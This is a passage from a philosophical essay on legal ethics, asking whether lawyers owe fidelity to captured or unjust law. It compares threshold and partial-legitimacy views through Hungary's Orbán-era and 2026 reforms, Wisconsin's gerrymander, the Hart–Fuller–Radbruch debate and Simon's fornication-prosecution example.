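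Parliament lowered the retirement age to 62 for judges on the ordinary courts. The oldest judges tended to run the courts, so this opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies. Here the government did overstep the law. Hungary's Constitutional Court struck the measure down in 2012, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled against it later that year, but by then the government had filled many of the posts.

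The new constitution halved the size of parliament, which most people welcomed, and the government used the change to redraw every district. Districts ranged from about 60,000 to 90,000 voters, with the larger ones in opposition strongholds. One study found that if Fidesz and the left won equal numbers of votes, Fidesz would come out ten seats ahead. Parliament set the boundaries in a statute that only a two-thirds vote could change. A media council under Fidesz control could impose ruinous fines on news outlets, and Orbán's friends bought up outlets that had lost their state advertising. In the 2022 campaign, public television gave the opposition's leader only five minutes of airtime on a Wednesday morning.

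Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats again in 2014 and 2018, each time with less than half the vote, and again in 2022 with 54 per cent. A Hungarian lawyer who checked these measures against the constitution would have found nearly all of them valid, because the people who made them could also rewrite the constitution. She therefore cannot judge from legal validity whether the argument for fidelity still holds.

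### What Wendel's reply assumes

Wendel's reply works for the copyright statute because the statute's opponents could try again. The owners had won a vote, but they had not changed how Congress was elected or who sat on the Supreme Court. The publisher could join with librarians and technology companies that also wanted shorter terms, and they might win the next time. Congress has not extended the terms since. Frost's poems of 1923 became free to print in January 2019, and the cartoon followed in 2024.

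A Hungarian who objected to the district boundaries in 2014 was in a different position. She could vote, but the boundaries reduced the effect of her vote, and changing them required two-thirds of parliament. If Wendel told her that every procedure is open to capture and that she should use the procedure to put things right, she could answer that Fidesz had captured that procedure. She could also answer that the government, rather than she, had opened a new dispute about whether the procedures were fair when it rewrote them without the opposition's agreement.

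This suggests that lawyers owe fidelity to a captured law as long as its opponents can still undo the capture by the means the system provides, but that the argument for fidelity no longer supports the law once the capture has disabled those means. This limit follows from Wendel's own premises, since he asks the losers to accept a settlement as provisional, and a settlement that nobody can reopen isn't provisional. It also explains why a bad electoral map is a different problem from a bad statute, even if the statute costs people more money.

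### Testing the line

Hungary's 2026 election seems at first to refute any claim that the capture there had gone too far. Scheppele wrote in 2022 that Orbán could stay in power "indefinitely" while he controlled the electoral rules, but on 12 April 2026 he lost to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Végh (2026), in *The Limits of Electoral Autocracy*, points out that Fidesz lost under the electoral system it had built to protect itself. That system rewarded whoever won the countryside, and this time Magyar did. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, gives Tisza 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, nearly the reverse of the result four years earlier. If voters could still remove the government through elections in 2026, perhaps Hungarian lawyers had owed the electoral law their full fidelity all along.

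But only a two-thirds majority could break what Orbán had entrenched, according to *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026). A later essay, *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026), describes obstacles that faced even Magyar's government. Orbán's appointees held office for six, nine or even twelve years. Three of them formed a Fiscal Council that had to approve the national budget. If parliament failed to pass a budget by the end of March, the president, whom Fidesz had also chosen, could dissolve it and call a new election. Magyar's majority could at least try to remove these people by amending the constitution. A government with 55 per cent of the seats would have faced the same obstacles without that remedy, and with the district map still in place.

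Magyar also had help from outside the Hungarian system. The state prosecutor wanted to charge him for throwing someone's phone into the Danube, but he was a member of the European Parliament, which refused to lift his immunity. A candidate without that protection might have spent the campaign in court.

So opponents must have a realistic chance of undoing the capture, not just a conceivable one, on terms not much harder than those on which the government carried it out. Fidesz had won its two-thirds majority in a free and fair election, but Tisza had to win the same majority with the broadcasters, the prosecutor and the security services against it. Hungary's electoral law therefore failed this test well before 2026, even though an election eventually removed the people who had made it. The law on selling a used car was not part of the capture, and a Budapest lawyer had the same reasons to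 respect it as before.

Wisconsin is a closer case. In 2018 Democrats won about 53 per cent of the votes for the lower house of the state legislature but only 36 of its 99 seats, because Republicans had drawn the districts. Voters could not realistically change the map through the legislature, but they could still elect the state's supreme court justices in statewide contests, which the map did not affect. An election in 2023 changed the court's majority, the new majority struck the map down that December, and the state had a new one two months later. Because voters still had this route, the test does not release lawyers from their duty of fidelity to the old map. People who had voted under it for more than a decade may find this conclusion too lenient.

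Wendel could object that the line brings back the regress, because lawyers must predict whether a government can still lose, and Scheppele got this wrong after studying Hungary for years. The objection has force, but much of what a lawyer needs to know is not a prediction. She can check whether a statute requires a two-thirds vote to amend it, compare the number of voters in two districts, and look up when a judge's term ends. People who disagree about Orbán can agree that one district has 90,000 voters and another has 60,000. They may still disagree about what such facts show together, since Germany also gives its constitutional judges twelve-year terms and nobody thinks this shows that a party has captured the court. A lawyer therefore needs to find several such measures working together before she concludes that the line has been crossed, and in doubtful cases she should assume that it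 has not.

A lawyer also has reason to act early. Cummings urges lawyers to file disciplinary complaints against government lawyers who break the rules, and to do so while the bodies that hear the complaints are still independent. He concedes that recent complaints have mostly failed and that some scholars fear a backlash. Such complaints are lawful, so a lawyer can file them without deciding whether any duty has lapsed.

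### Undoing the capture

Magyar's government has used the same two-thirds power to dismantle Orbán's system. *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier* (2026), an analysis by the Warsaw research centre OSW, reports that in June 2026 parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served, which in practice bars Orbán from returning. In July parliament passed a further amendment by 139 votes to 6, while Fidesz boycotted the vote. The amendment let parliament remove the president if he refused to sign a constitutional amendment, and it set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges, according to Xinhua's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). The court's president, a founding member of Fidesz, was 70 and had a term running to 2037.

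The resemblance to 2011 is uncomfortable. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), published before the vote, compares the retirement rule with the one Fidesz had used against senior judges and complains that the public had only five days to comment. The constitution already allowed the president to be impeached, but the process would have been conducted by the Constitutional Court, whose judges Fidesz had chosen. The government promised wider consultation on an entirely new constitution. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, considers removing the two officials dangerous but necessary.

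Both governments followed the amendment procedure, so their measures are equally valid. The dividing line can distinguish them only by what happens to the people who lost. Removing an official whom the last government installed to outlast it may make the system easier to change, but not if his replacement is equally loyal to the new government and serves an equally long term. The electoral law matters even more, because it still lets a party with little more than half the vote rewrite the constitution. In the ECPS interview *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele lists changing that law as a priority, along with reforming the Constitutional Court and strengthening judicial checks. She says the real test of a democracy is the next election rather than the first. If Tisza keeps the law and fills the long-term posts with its own people, a lawyer who supports Fidesz could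 make the same complaint in 2030 that Orbán's opponents could make in 2022.

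## Threshold views

A Budapest lawyer who applied the test for capture would have had to take Hungary's laws one at a time, and would have reached one answer for the electoral law and another for the law on selling a used car. Wendel asks for a simpler judgment. His lawyer asks whether her society as a whole is fair enough, and if it is, she owes fidelity to all of its valid law. This is a threshold view, and we can state it exactly. Let L be the legitimacy of a society's legal order, t the minimum it must reach, and W the full weight of the lawyer's duty. Then:

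- if L is at or above t, fidelity has weight W;
- if L is below t, fidelity has no weight.

Wendel holds that valid law gives lawyers very weighty reasons, but that stronger reasons can outweigh them, so W, the weight of those reasons, is large but not infinite. This is a threshold view because W is the same for every country that meets the legitimacy threshold, so lawyers owe as much fidelity to the law of a country that barely meets it as to the law of an admirable one.

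According to Simon, Wendel's book places Nazi Germany, which was fundamentally and pervasively unjust, below the threshold t and a "tolerably fair" society above it. Once a lawyer has decided her society is tolerably fair, Wendel does not encourage her to examine the fairness of its structures further. He says legal entitlements are meant to be "relatively insensitive to justice or injustice in particular cases". Simon leaves open whether the presumption in favour of law is absent in a society like Nazi Germany or present but nearly always rebutted. If it were only rebutted, a lawyer who lied to a Nazi court to save a client would still have wronged the court, which is hard to believe. The threshold view avoids this result because the duty lapses below t.

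### What other thresholds measure

Rawls also used a threshold, but his is a threshold of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that people have a natural duty, which doesn't depend on their consent, to support and comply with just institutions. Greenawalt (1985), in *The Natural Duty to Obey the Law*, explains that this duty holds only in constitutional orders that are just or nearly just, though within them it covers unjust laws as well. A country with fair elections whose voters kept choosing to leave the poor without medical care might pass Wendel's test and fail Rawls's. Rawls also added a qualification that Wendel's version lacks. He thought the burden of injustice should fall more or less evenly on different groups over time, and that the duty to comply becomes doubtful for a minority that has borne that burden for many years.

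The best-known threshold applies to single statutes. Radbruch set it out in *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law* (1946), after twelve years of Nazi rule. Under his formula, a duly enacted statute normally prevails even if it is unjust, because people need to be able to rely on the law, and he counted that certainty as part of justice. The statute fails if its conflict with justice becomes intolerable, or if the lawmakers made no attempt at justice and deliberately betrayed equality, which he regarded as the core of justice. His examples include statutes that treated human beings as subhuman.

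Radbruch admitted that nobody could define intolerable injustice more precisely, but he thought the equality test perfectly clear. The test is clear when lawmakers announce their purpose, as John B. Knox did at Alabama's convention in 1901, but less so when they leave it unstated and write a poll tax that never mentions race.

Radbruch's formula tests whether a statute is valid law, which only partly settles whether a lawyer has a duty of fidelity to it. A statute that fails the test was never law, so no such duty arose. But a lawyer may have no duty to a valid statute either. The colonel's housing decree was cruel to eighteen-year-olds but probably not intolerable in Radbruch's sense, so it would count as valid law. Wendel's argument still gives lawyers no reason to respect it, because only the colonel had a say in it.

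The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that Radbruch had put too much weight on legal validity. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) defended legal positivism, the view that whether a rule is law is a separate question from whether it is good. He discussed a woman who wanted to be rid of her husband and in 1944 reported him for insulting Hitler while home on leave from the army. A court sentenced him to death, but the authorities sent him back to the front instead. In 1949 a West German court convicted her of unlawfully depriving him of his liberty. As Hart understood the case, the court convicted her on the ground that the Nazi statutes against such remarks had never been law.

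Hart objected that striking down the Nazi statutes hid a hard choice. Germany could leave the woman who had reported her husband unpunished, or it could punish her under an openly retrospective statute and admit that it was sacrificing an important principle. He preferred to say that "laws may be law but too evil to be obeyed", which anyone can understand without a theory of what law is. H. O. Pappe showed in 1960 that the report Hart had relied on was wrong and that the court had not struck the statutes down. It convicted the woman because no law had required her to report her husband and she had done so for private reasons. Hart accepted the correction and afterwards treated his version as hypothetical, which leaves his argument intact.

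Hart gave no formula for deciding when a law is too evil to obey. Dyzenhaus, in *Dworkin and Unjust Law*, points out that Hart's maxim also addresses only the citizen's question of whether to obey a law, and not the judge's question of whether to apply it to somebody else. Hart seems not to have thought that judges could refuse. A lawyer's question falls somewhere between the two, since she does not decide cases but helps apply the law to people.

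Fuller (1958) answered Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, published in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. He objected that Hart wrote as if the Nazis had run an ordinary legal system for wicked purposes. In the summer of 1934, Hitler had more than seventy people killed in a purge of his own party, then had his cabinet pass a law that retroactively legalized the killings. One of the statutes in the informer case punished only public attacks on the nation's will to fight, but the courts applied it to private remarks. When the government found even such laws inconvenient, it bypassed them and acted through the party in the streets. Fuller concluded that a dictatorship can depart so far from legality that it "ceases to be a legal system".

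Fuller's threshold therefore measures legality, which also explains why lawyers owe fidelity to law, a point Hart left obscure. Fuller reads Hart as treating law as a morally neutral fact that somehow creates a moral duty to obey it, alongside a separate duty to be decent, with no way to compare the two duties. If lawyers owe fidelity because government by known rules is worth having, they stop owing it when such government collapses. But legality doesn't require a government to give its people a say, so South Africa's parliament might have stayed above Fuller's threshold for years after it had fallen below Wendel's.

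### The case for a line

Suppose a manufacturer's lawyer finds a damaging test report that the plaintiff has requested and that the court's rules require her to hand over. If fidelity came in degrees, she could tell herself that the rules deserved a little less respect because a gerrymandered legislature had approved them. Her client is paying her to find reasons, so she would probably decide that the rules deserved as little respect as her case required. Under a threshold view, she would have to conclude that her whole country had fallen below the minimum for legitimacy, which is hard to believe merely because it would help in a product liability case.

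A threshold also lets lawyers rely on each other. The plaintiff's lawyer discloses his client's medical records partly because he expects the opposing lawyer to disclose the test report. If each discounted the law by their own judgment, neither could predict what the other would withhold. This predictability matters more when people distrust their opponents. Wendel argues in his 2021 essay that intense political polarisation makes the values of the rule of law paramount for legal ethics, which would give him reason to oppose letting Republican and Democratic lawyers discount statutes passed by the other party.

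Rawls and other defenders of a broad duty to obey also argue, on Greenawalt's reading, that even honest citizens find it hard to tell just laws from unjust ones. If citizens thought they had to obey only the just ones, they would disobey many just laws by mistake.

German history gives this worry some support, because German judges did great harm when they felt free to look behind the law to their own idea of justice. Radbruch blamed positivism, and the slogan "a law is a law", for leaving German lawyers defenceless against Hitler. Hart and Fuller both accepted that positivism had been dominant among those lawyers, but the law professor Oren Gross argues that it had not. Many Weimar judges were conservatives who disliked the republic and appealed to rights above the constitution to resist its legislation. The positivists were more likely to defend the republic. After 1933, judges treated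 the older laws as open to reinterpretation but followed the new Nazi ones to the letter.

A legitimacy threshold alone would not have restrained Weimar judges who disliked the republic's social legislation, because they could have said that the republic fell below it. The strength of that claim depends on what the threshold measures. The republic did well by a standard like Wendel's for most of its life, since it held free elections in which these judges could have voted for other parties. They could fault it more easily by a standard of justice that they supplied themselves.

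Wendel also appeals to Robert Bolt's play *A Man for All Seasons*, in which Thomas More refuses to order the arrest of a dangerous man who has broken no law. More says that if people cut down the laws to get at the Devil, they will have nowhere to hide when he turns on them. Simon has always been puzzled that lawyers admire this scene, because More keeps to the law and his enemies kill him lawlessly anyway. The scene supports fidelity only where the law also binds those in power to some degree, which is roughly what a threshold is supposed to establish.

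Simon makes a better objection in a footnote. A regulator may have to write categorical rules because it cannot trust lawyers in general to judge well, but that doesn't mean a particular lawyer should distrust her own judgment when the facts are plain. Wendel could answer that nearly every lawyer thinks her facts are plain. Even so, the advantages of a threshold are mostly reasons for a bar association to enforce one. They don't show that a lawyer's duty is constant above the threshold and absent below it.

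### Borderline countries

"Tolerably fair", "nearly just" and "intolerable" are vague, which may make them hard to apply, but vague standards can still be useful. Juries apply "reasonable doubt" although nobody can say exactly where it begins, and nobody needs a sharper definition of "tolerably fair" to see that Nazi Germany was not. A defender of the threshold can add that lawyers should treat the duty as binding in doubtful cases.

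This advice works well if doubtful cases are few, but Hungary was one for more than a decade. A lawyer there could have followed the advice throughout her early career without learning whether she owed the duty. The vagueness also matters more here than for a duty that weakens gradually, because whether she owes the duty at all depends on which side of the line her country is on.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the threshold. Suppose legitimacy runs from 0 to 100, the threshold t is 50, and the full weight of fidelity, W, is 10. Court rules require a lawyer to hand over a document held by her client, a small builder. The reasons for hiding it, including the jobs he would have to cut if she handed it over, have a weight of 4. In a country that scores 51, fidelity outweighs them by 10 to 4, and she hands it over. Then the government packs a provincial court and the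 score falls to 49. Fidelity now has no weight, so as far as the law's claim on her goes, she may hide the document, even for a reason with a weight of 0.1, such as avoiding an afternoon of photocopying. Yet her duty did not change at all while the country's score fell from 95 to 51 over the previous ten years.

Part of this problem affects every view. Suppose that the weight of fidelity were proportional to legitimacy, so that it was 5.1 at a score of 51 and 4.9 at 49. The lawyer would hand the document over at both scores, but below 40 she would withhold it, because the duty would weigh less than the opposing reasons, which weigh 4. She has to do one or the other, so on any view a small change in legitimacy must tip the decision somewhere. The views differ in what she still owes the court after withholding the document. At a score of 39 on the proportional view, she has overridden a duty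 with a weight of 3.9. She would have reason to regret it and make amends, and saving an afternoon's photocopying would not have justified her. On the threshold view, she owes the court nothing once the score drops below 50.

Defenders can point out that the law contains many such jumps. People get the vote on their eighteenth birthday although they are no wiser than the day before. We accept this because the alternative is to let officials judge each person's fitness to vote, a power Mississippi's registrars used to keep Black citizens from voting. But the comparison is limited because no document can settle whether a country is legitimate the way a birth certificate settles a person's age. If the threshold were 50, two careful lawyers on opposite sides of the same lawsuit could put their country at 51 and 49. One would hand over her documents while the other kept his, so in cases near the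 threshold lawyers would lack the shared expectations that were supposed to justify it.

The better reply is that lawyers have reasons to be honest besides fidelity to law. The plaintiff has relied on the other side's disclosure, and the judge may be honest. Those reasons remain when the legitimacy score drops from 51 to 49, so the lawyer's conduct should change much less than her duty of fidelity does. But the more weight we give to this reply, the less useful the threshold is for deciding what she should do.

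### One verdict on a whole society

Simon objects that Wendel allows only a "global" judgment, which does not encourage a lawyer to ask whether the procedure behind a particular law worked. Under this approach, a lawyer in the case of the pregnant women charged with fornication would note that the United States in the 1970s was tolerably fair, and the history of the statute and the choice of defendants would not affect her duty.

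Threshold views give a single verdict on a whole legal system, and for the United States in 1962 either verdict has implausible results. If the system was tolerably fair, lawyers owed full fidelity to the statutes of the Mississippi legislature, which almost no Black resident had helped to elect. If it was not, a lawyer in Oregon owed no fidelity to Oregon's contract law. Luban makes the related criticism that Wendel's view is too complacent about the American system.

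Simon also mentions Atticus Finch, the lawyer in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Finch joins the sheriff in concealing that a recluse, Boo Radley, killed a man to protect Finch's children. Simon attributes this to their distrust of the local courts. This is doubtful, because the sheriff seems more worried that the town would shower Radley with unwanted attention than that a jury would convict him. A better example of distrust in local courts is the trial of Tom Robinson, a Black man Finch defends. A white jury convicts Robinson of a rape he plainly did not commit. A reader can believe that the courts of that Alabama county were unfit to try Robinson without concluding anything about courts elsewhere, such as those in Vermont.

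Wendel's best answer is that a tolerably fair society can correct its local failures. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act, and federal courts struck down segregation. He can add that his view allows lawyers to assist open civil disobedience, a common response to local injustice. And a lawyer has less opportunity to deceive herself about a whole society than about one statute that stands in her client's way.

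The answer would be stronger if correction had come sooner. Black Mississippians waited some seventy-five years after the convention of 1890, and most of those who were adults when it met did not live to see the Act. Anyone who asks them to accept Mississippi's laws as reasonable for the time being has to explain how long they can be expected to wait. Rawls's qualification about long-suffering minorities seems right here, and it rules out a single verdict on a whole society, because the same society can be above the threshold for most of its citizens and below it for some. If a defender of the threshold accepts this, it is difficult to see why lawyers should not also distinguish between institutions or between laws, which is the alternative Simon's complaint suggests.

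### Ordinary law under bad regimes

Greenawalt concludes more generally that the justice of a law or regime does not sharply divide cases where people have a duty to obey from cases where they don't. Some of his reasons concern just regimes. A good government passes many trivial and overbroad laws, and he doubts that breaking one harmlessly is always wrong. A just law can also have unjust applications, even if nobody could have drafted it better. When a law in a fairly just society is clearly unjust, he thinks the duty to support good institutions conflicts with the duty not to support injustice, so people have to consider the likely consequences. When they are unsure whether the law is unjust, he thinks they should perhaps treat themselves as bound by it.

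Greenawalt's argument about unjust regimes bears more directly on the threshold. He separates laws that coordinate people or restrain them from harming one another, such as traffic laws and laws against assault, from laws that mainly keep a government in power, such as a ban on foreign broadcasts. Laws of the first kind often stay much the same after an invasion or a coup. He observes that most German civil and criminal law did not change radically under Hitler, and he would find it surprising if people's duties under it had lapsed overnight. Only the government in power can coordinate people, and if it does so fairly, they have reason to comply.

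Greenawalt finds no such duty to obey laws that prop up an unjust regime. He accepts that almost any government is better than anarchy, but he denies that this gives everyone a duty to preserve the one they have, because the realistic alternative is nearly always another government. So people should compare a regime with whatever would probably replace it. Taxes are a hard case because they pay for both roads and secret police. If a taxpayer sends only the half that she thinks should go on roads, the government will spend half of that on the police too.

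A defender of the threshold can accept most of this. Greenawalt writes about citizens' obedience, and much of what he describes is a duty to other people. Like the lawyer in the small country, a lawyer under a dictatorship can tell her client to obey the traffic laws for the other drivers' sake, without owing the dictator's decrees a good-faith reading. On this reply, the respect owed to a fair procedure lapses below t, but the practical reasons to follow a useful rule remain.

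The reply is sound for decrees that the dictator issues, but it works poorly for laws he inherited. The German Civil Code came into force in 1900, and nobody owed it less respect in 1934 because of how Hitler had come to power. If the code's authority depended on the institutions that had made and kept it, judging the new regime illegitimate does not obviously remove that authority.

But a lawyer who trusted the civil code because its text had not changed would have made a serious mistake. Gross describes how German legal scholars and judges reinterpreted legal capacity, a person's standing to hold rights and make contracts. Under the code, people lost it only when they died. Without any amendment, scholars restricted it to members of the German people, and courts compared Jews to the dead. Fuller and Greenawalt both took comfort in the survival of ordinary private law, Fuller because he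 saw no comparable deterioration there. But a Jewish shopkeeper trying to enforce a lease could find that private law no longer protected him at all. A lawyer could not have told which parts of the code were still sound by judging the regime as a whole or by reading the text.

### Who may decide

Radbruch did not want every judge to strike down statutes on his own initiative. He knew how dangerous his formula could be to legal certainty, and he reserved the power to a higher court or to legislation. To deal with the informers, he, Hart and Fuller all preferred a retrospective statute. Fuller favored one because he thought it would mark a sharp break with the past and let the courts return to normal work sooner.

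All three were writing after the regime had fallen, when a new legislature could pass judgment on the old one. A German lawyer in 1938 had no such body, since the legitimacy of the legislature and the higher courts was itself in question. Her profession could not have decided for her either, because the main association of German lawyers had merged into a Nazi organisation in 1933. When a whole society falls below the threshold, the official bodies that could announce it will probably have fallen below it as well.

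That leaves the individual lawyer, whose position is less alarming than Wasserstrom's oligarchy suggests. When a court in Wiesbaden held in 1945 that the statutes confiscating Jewish property had been void from the start, it ruled on other people's rights. A lawyer who concludes that her duty has lapsed decides only how she will act, and others may later judge that she was wrong. Some people can't avoid making the decision. In 1984 a South African law professor, Raymond Wacks, urged his country's liberal judges to resign. As Dyzenhaus explains it, Wacks reasoned that the best account of apartheid law was by then a white supremacist one, so judges who did their duty would have to apply it. A judge who rejected his advice, like one who resigned, made a judgment about the legal order that no institution had authorised her to make.

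A lawyer can at least judge whether injustice is extreme in a way that other people can check. Dyzenhaus argues that the standard of extreme injustice must come from law's own commitment to treating those it addresses as equals. Lawyers who use such a standard can point to evidence, such as a statute that legalises seventy killings after the event, or courts that ignore the word "publicly" in a statute. The Weimar judges, who appealed to rights above the constitution, had much less evidence of this kind.

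The threshold view itself provides one more restraint. If the whole society is below the threshold, every lawyer's duty has lapsed, including opposing counsel's. If the builder's lawyer hides her document on this ground, she must accept that her opponent owes the court no more fidelity than she does. This should make her hesitate if she needs his disclosure as much as he needs hers, but it will not deter a client who has the only damaging document in the case.

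## Partial legitimacy

Partial legitimacy is the view that legitimacy can hold for some laws, institutions, subject matters or persons and fail for others. Which of these ways a lawyer uses to divide up the legal order can determine whether she still owes a court the truth.

### How to divide a legal order

The smallest part of a legal system that can lose legitimacy is a single law. Hungary's electoral law could lose its claim to a lawyer's fidelity while its law on used-car sales kept that claim. A judgment that an institution is illegitimate covers all of its decisions. Once Fidesz controlled the media council, a lawyer had reason to distrust every fine it imposed, including those a neutral regulator would also have imposed. A judgment about a subject matter applies whichever institution acts. If no government may license newspapers, a licensing law has no claim on a lawyer, whether an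 elected parliament or a ministry made it. Legitimacy can also differ from person to person. South Africa's urban areas law had no claim to respect as it applied to the factory worker, who could not vote and carried a burden that the voters had spared themselves.

Within each part, legitimacy may be all-or-nothing or a matter of degree. In the all-or-nothing form, each part has its own cut-off. In the graded form, the weight of the duty rises with the legitimacy of the part. Let ℓ be that legitimacy, from 0 to 1, and W the full weight of fidelity. The simplest version makes the weight of the duty, w, proportional to ℓ:

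w = W × ℓ

This lets each law have its own weight, rather than setting a single cut-off for a whole country. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 10. A tax statute that parliament passed after a full debate might have a weight of 9, and one it rushed through in two days a weight of 6. A lawyer whose reasons for disregarding the statute had a weight of 7 would be wrong to act on them in the first case but not in the second. In the second case, she would still owe something to the people who made the statute.

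Neither form suits every defect. The rushed debate gave opponents some hearing, so they plausibly owe the result some respect, but the loser owes no respect to a bribed arbitrator's award. Greenawalt also identifies two features of a duty that limit the graded form. A duty must be able to prevail over at least slightly better consequences, and someone who fails in it without an excuse deserves blame. A duty with a weight of 0.1 barely has the first feature, and it is hard to imagine blaming anyone for neglecting it. Near the bottom of the scale, the graded form therefore gives much the same result as a lapse.

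### Authority over some people and some matters

Raz (1985) argues in *The Obligation to Obey* that the duty to obey varies between people and between kinds of case, even in a reasonably just state. He gives three examples. A man whose tools could injure passers-by must follow the official safety rules, because the experts who wrote them know more than he does. Visitors to a beauty spot have no reason to give up barbecues while everyone else lights them, since the damage is done anyway. They gain a reason when the government bans barbecues outside a few sites, if the ban might reverse the trend. Finally, someone who opposes nuclear power should not block the road to a construction site, because others might copy him and weaken a government that does much good.

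None of these reasons covers every law. The expert pharmacologist learns nothing from the drug regulator. Some laws do not coordinate anybody, and a breach that nobody discovers usually leaves the government as strong as before. Raz accepts a common core of duties, such as paying tax, that probably bind everyone equally. For other duties, he takes what he elsewhere calls a "piecemeal approach". Dagger illustrates this approach with an expert mechanic, who may be outside the government's authority on whether his car is roadworthy but under it on drugs. The reverse may hold for the pharmacologist.

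A client's expertise is a poor reason to vary a lawyer's duty. Suppose the pharmacologist wants to sell a new drug before the regulator has approved it, and she knows more than the regulator. Her lawyer still ought not to help her disguise the sale, because the patients who buy the drug cannot check her expertise, and the lawyer probably can't either. Dagger makes a similar complaint about citizens. He asks us to imagine one citizen explaining to another why only the other has to obey a law. "I know better" sounds arrogant, but it sounds quite different when a factory worker tells a white voter that people like the voter made the law and that it burdens only people like the worker. Wendel can therefore borrow Raz's idea that authority has gaps, but he has to locate them by asking who had a say in the law and who bears its burden.

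Dagger reports two more objections to the piecemeal approach. Christopher Bennett argues that people owe obedience to a governing body because of its position, not because following its orders helps on particular matters. Christiano argues that the approach allows "ferociously unjust regimes" to have legitimate authority. Both objections are weaker against a version based on fair procedure. In that version, position still matters, but legitimacy depends on how the body came to hold its position over these people and this subject. A vicious regime therefore has no right to command, even if people have practical reasons to follow its traffic laws.

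Another way to limit authority is by subject matter. On David Copp's account, as Dagger describes it, a legitimate state has a sphere in which it may make law. Within that sphere, it can put residents under a duty simply by enacting a law, provided the law is "morally innocent". Dagger objects that this may yield only separate duties to obey particular laws rather than a general obligation to obey the law as such. A lawyer can accept this result, because her cases also involve one law at a time.

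Allen Buchanan, a political philosopher, gives partial legitimacy less certain support in *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002). He calls a government legitimate if it is morally justified in wielding political power. It must do a credible job of protecting the most basic human rights of everyone under it, respect those rights in the process, and not have wrongly deposed a legitimate government. Where democratic authorisation is possible, it needs that as well. A government passes or fails this test as a whole, and it could not pass for its white citizens alone, because the test covers everyone under its power. But Buchanan separates legitimacy from what he calls authoritativeness, which exists when the mere fact that someone has issued a rule is a compelling reason to follow it. Following Raz, he says that authoritativeness holds for a particular class of people and a particular domain.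 So he allows the reasons for compliance to vary in the way that partial legitimacy requires, though he does not make legitimacy itself a matter of degree.

Theorists of international law are more used to judging institutions separately, because there is no world government to judge as a whole. Lefkowitz's *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance* discusses the idea that an international institution or legal regime deserves deference if it helps those under it respond better to the reasons they have. On that approach, a body that sets aviation standards could deserve deference even if a trade tribunal did not.

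### A disused statute and a false story

Simon's example of the pregnant women charged with fornication tests these ideas well because it involves two laws of very different standing. Simon adds that most states with fornication statutes have not enforced them for decades, and that people of colour are a very small minority in the state where this prosecutor charges only poor women of colour.

The client has admitted to her lawyer that she broke the statute. The lawyer can argue in good faith that the prosecution invades her privacy, that it discriminates, and perhaps that the statute has lapsed through disuse (desuetude). The trial court will almost certainly reject these arguments, and an appeal would have only a slightly better chance. The case is humiliating the client, and a conviction could affect her for the rest of her life. Testimony that she and the child's father were in another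 state whenever they had sex would be false, but it would almost certainly save her. The question is whether the lawyer may present it.

A rule-based reading takes no account of who the defendants are. The legislature validly made the rule against perjury, lawyers may not help anyone break it, and neither prohibition has an exception for bad prosecutions. On this reading, the lawyer may make every honest argument she has, but she may not call the witnesses to tell that story. Any reason to do so anyway would come from outside legal ethics.

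Simon's reading relies on Dworkin's distinction between rules and principles. A rule either applies to a case or does not, whereas a principle has weight and may lose to a weightier one. Simon first illustrates the difference with a robbery trial in which a witness will say that the defendant was at the scene. The defence lawyer knows that this is true, and that the witness has an old conviction for perjury. No rule forbids her to use the conviction to make him look like a liar, so a lawyer who looks only for rules will do it if her client wants her to. A lawyer who looks for principles must weigh the principle that parties should not mislead a court against the principle that even a guilty defendant may make the prosecution prove its case. Principles can therefore restrict a lawyer where the rules leave her free. Wendel seems to agree with Simon about this witness.

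In the fornication case, the same method may loosen a restriction. The perjury rule gets its authority from principles of democracy, fairness and equality, so Simon asks how far those principles shaped the process that led to this prosecution, and finds little sign of them. He sets the principles of privacy, equal treatment and fair enforcement against the rule. He says that perjury is always bad, but that its main effect here would be to stop the enforcement of a statute that may deserve no respect. If presenting the false story would do the least damage to all these principles together, it might be the course most faithful to law. On this view, a lawyer who presented it would be fulfilling the duty of fidelity, which has neither lapsed nor been outweighed by anything outside the law.

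Judging law by law gives a different result. The fornication statute does badly on its own, since officials use it only against people who are unlikely to get it repealed. It also gives people poor notice. Simon argues, with support from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that people can foresee what the law will do mainly when it matches their ordinary expectations. A pregnant woman who applies for health care does not expect to be charged with a crime. Raz would also find little reason to obey the statute. He imagines a scheme against river pollution that everyone has forgotten ten years later, and concludes that there is no point in complying with it except to avoid a penalty or a misunderstanding. The lawyer therefore owes the fornication statute no fidelity. She need not urge anyone to comply with it or interpret its doubtful phrases to best serve its purpose.

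But the false story would break the perjury rule, which has a much stronger claim to the lawyer's fidelity. The rule binds every witness in the state, including the prosecutor's, and the client would depend on it if a clinic worker lied about her. If each law is judged separately, the defects of the fornication statute do not weaken the perjury rule, and the lawyer may not present the story. She reaches the same decision as the rule-based lawyer, although she thinks she owes the fornication statute nothing.

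Simon could reply that she has chosen too large a part. If she asked about the perjury rule only as it applies in this trial, she might find that its only effect was to keep an unfair prosecution going. This is a serious difficulty for partial legitimacy, because the smaller the parts, the closer the approach comes to Simon's case-by-case weighing. A lawyer who may divide a rule into its applications can probably find one in which the rule does no good.

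Judging legitimacy by institution does not settle the matter either, because the case involves more than one institution. The prosecutor's office has plainly misused its power, so the lawyer owes no deference to its decision to bring the charge. But if the trial judge rejects the constitutional arguments because precedent binds him, he is doing his job, and the lawyer owes him the truth. If he is helping the prosecutor target poor women of colour, the duty to be truthful to him may lapse along with the duty to respect the charge. Simon does not say which kind of judge he is, only that a defence would fail, which could happen before either.

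If the test is subject matter, the statute may fail simply because the private sexual conduct of adults lies outside the state's proper sphere. The lawyer would then owe it no fidelity even if the prosecutor charged rich white couples just as often. But many voters in the 1970s thought that sexual morality was the law's business, so this argument requires her to take a side in the sort of dispute that Wendel wanted elections to settle. It also would not justify presenting the false story, since testimony in court is certainly within the state's sphere.

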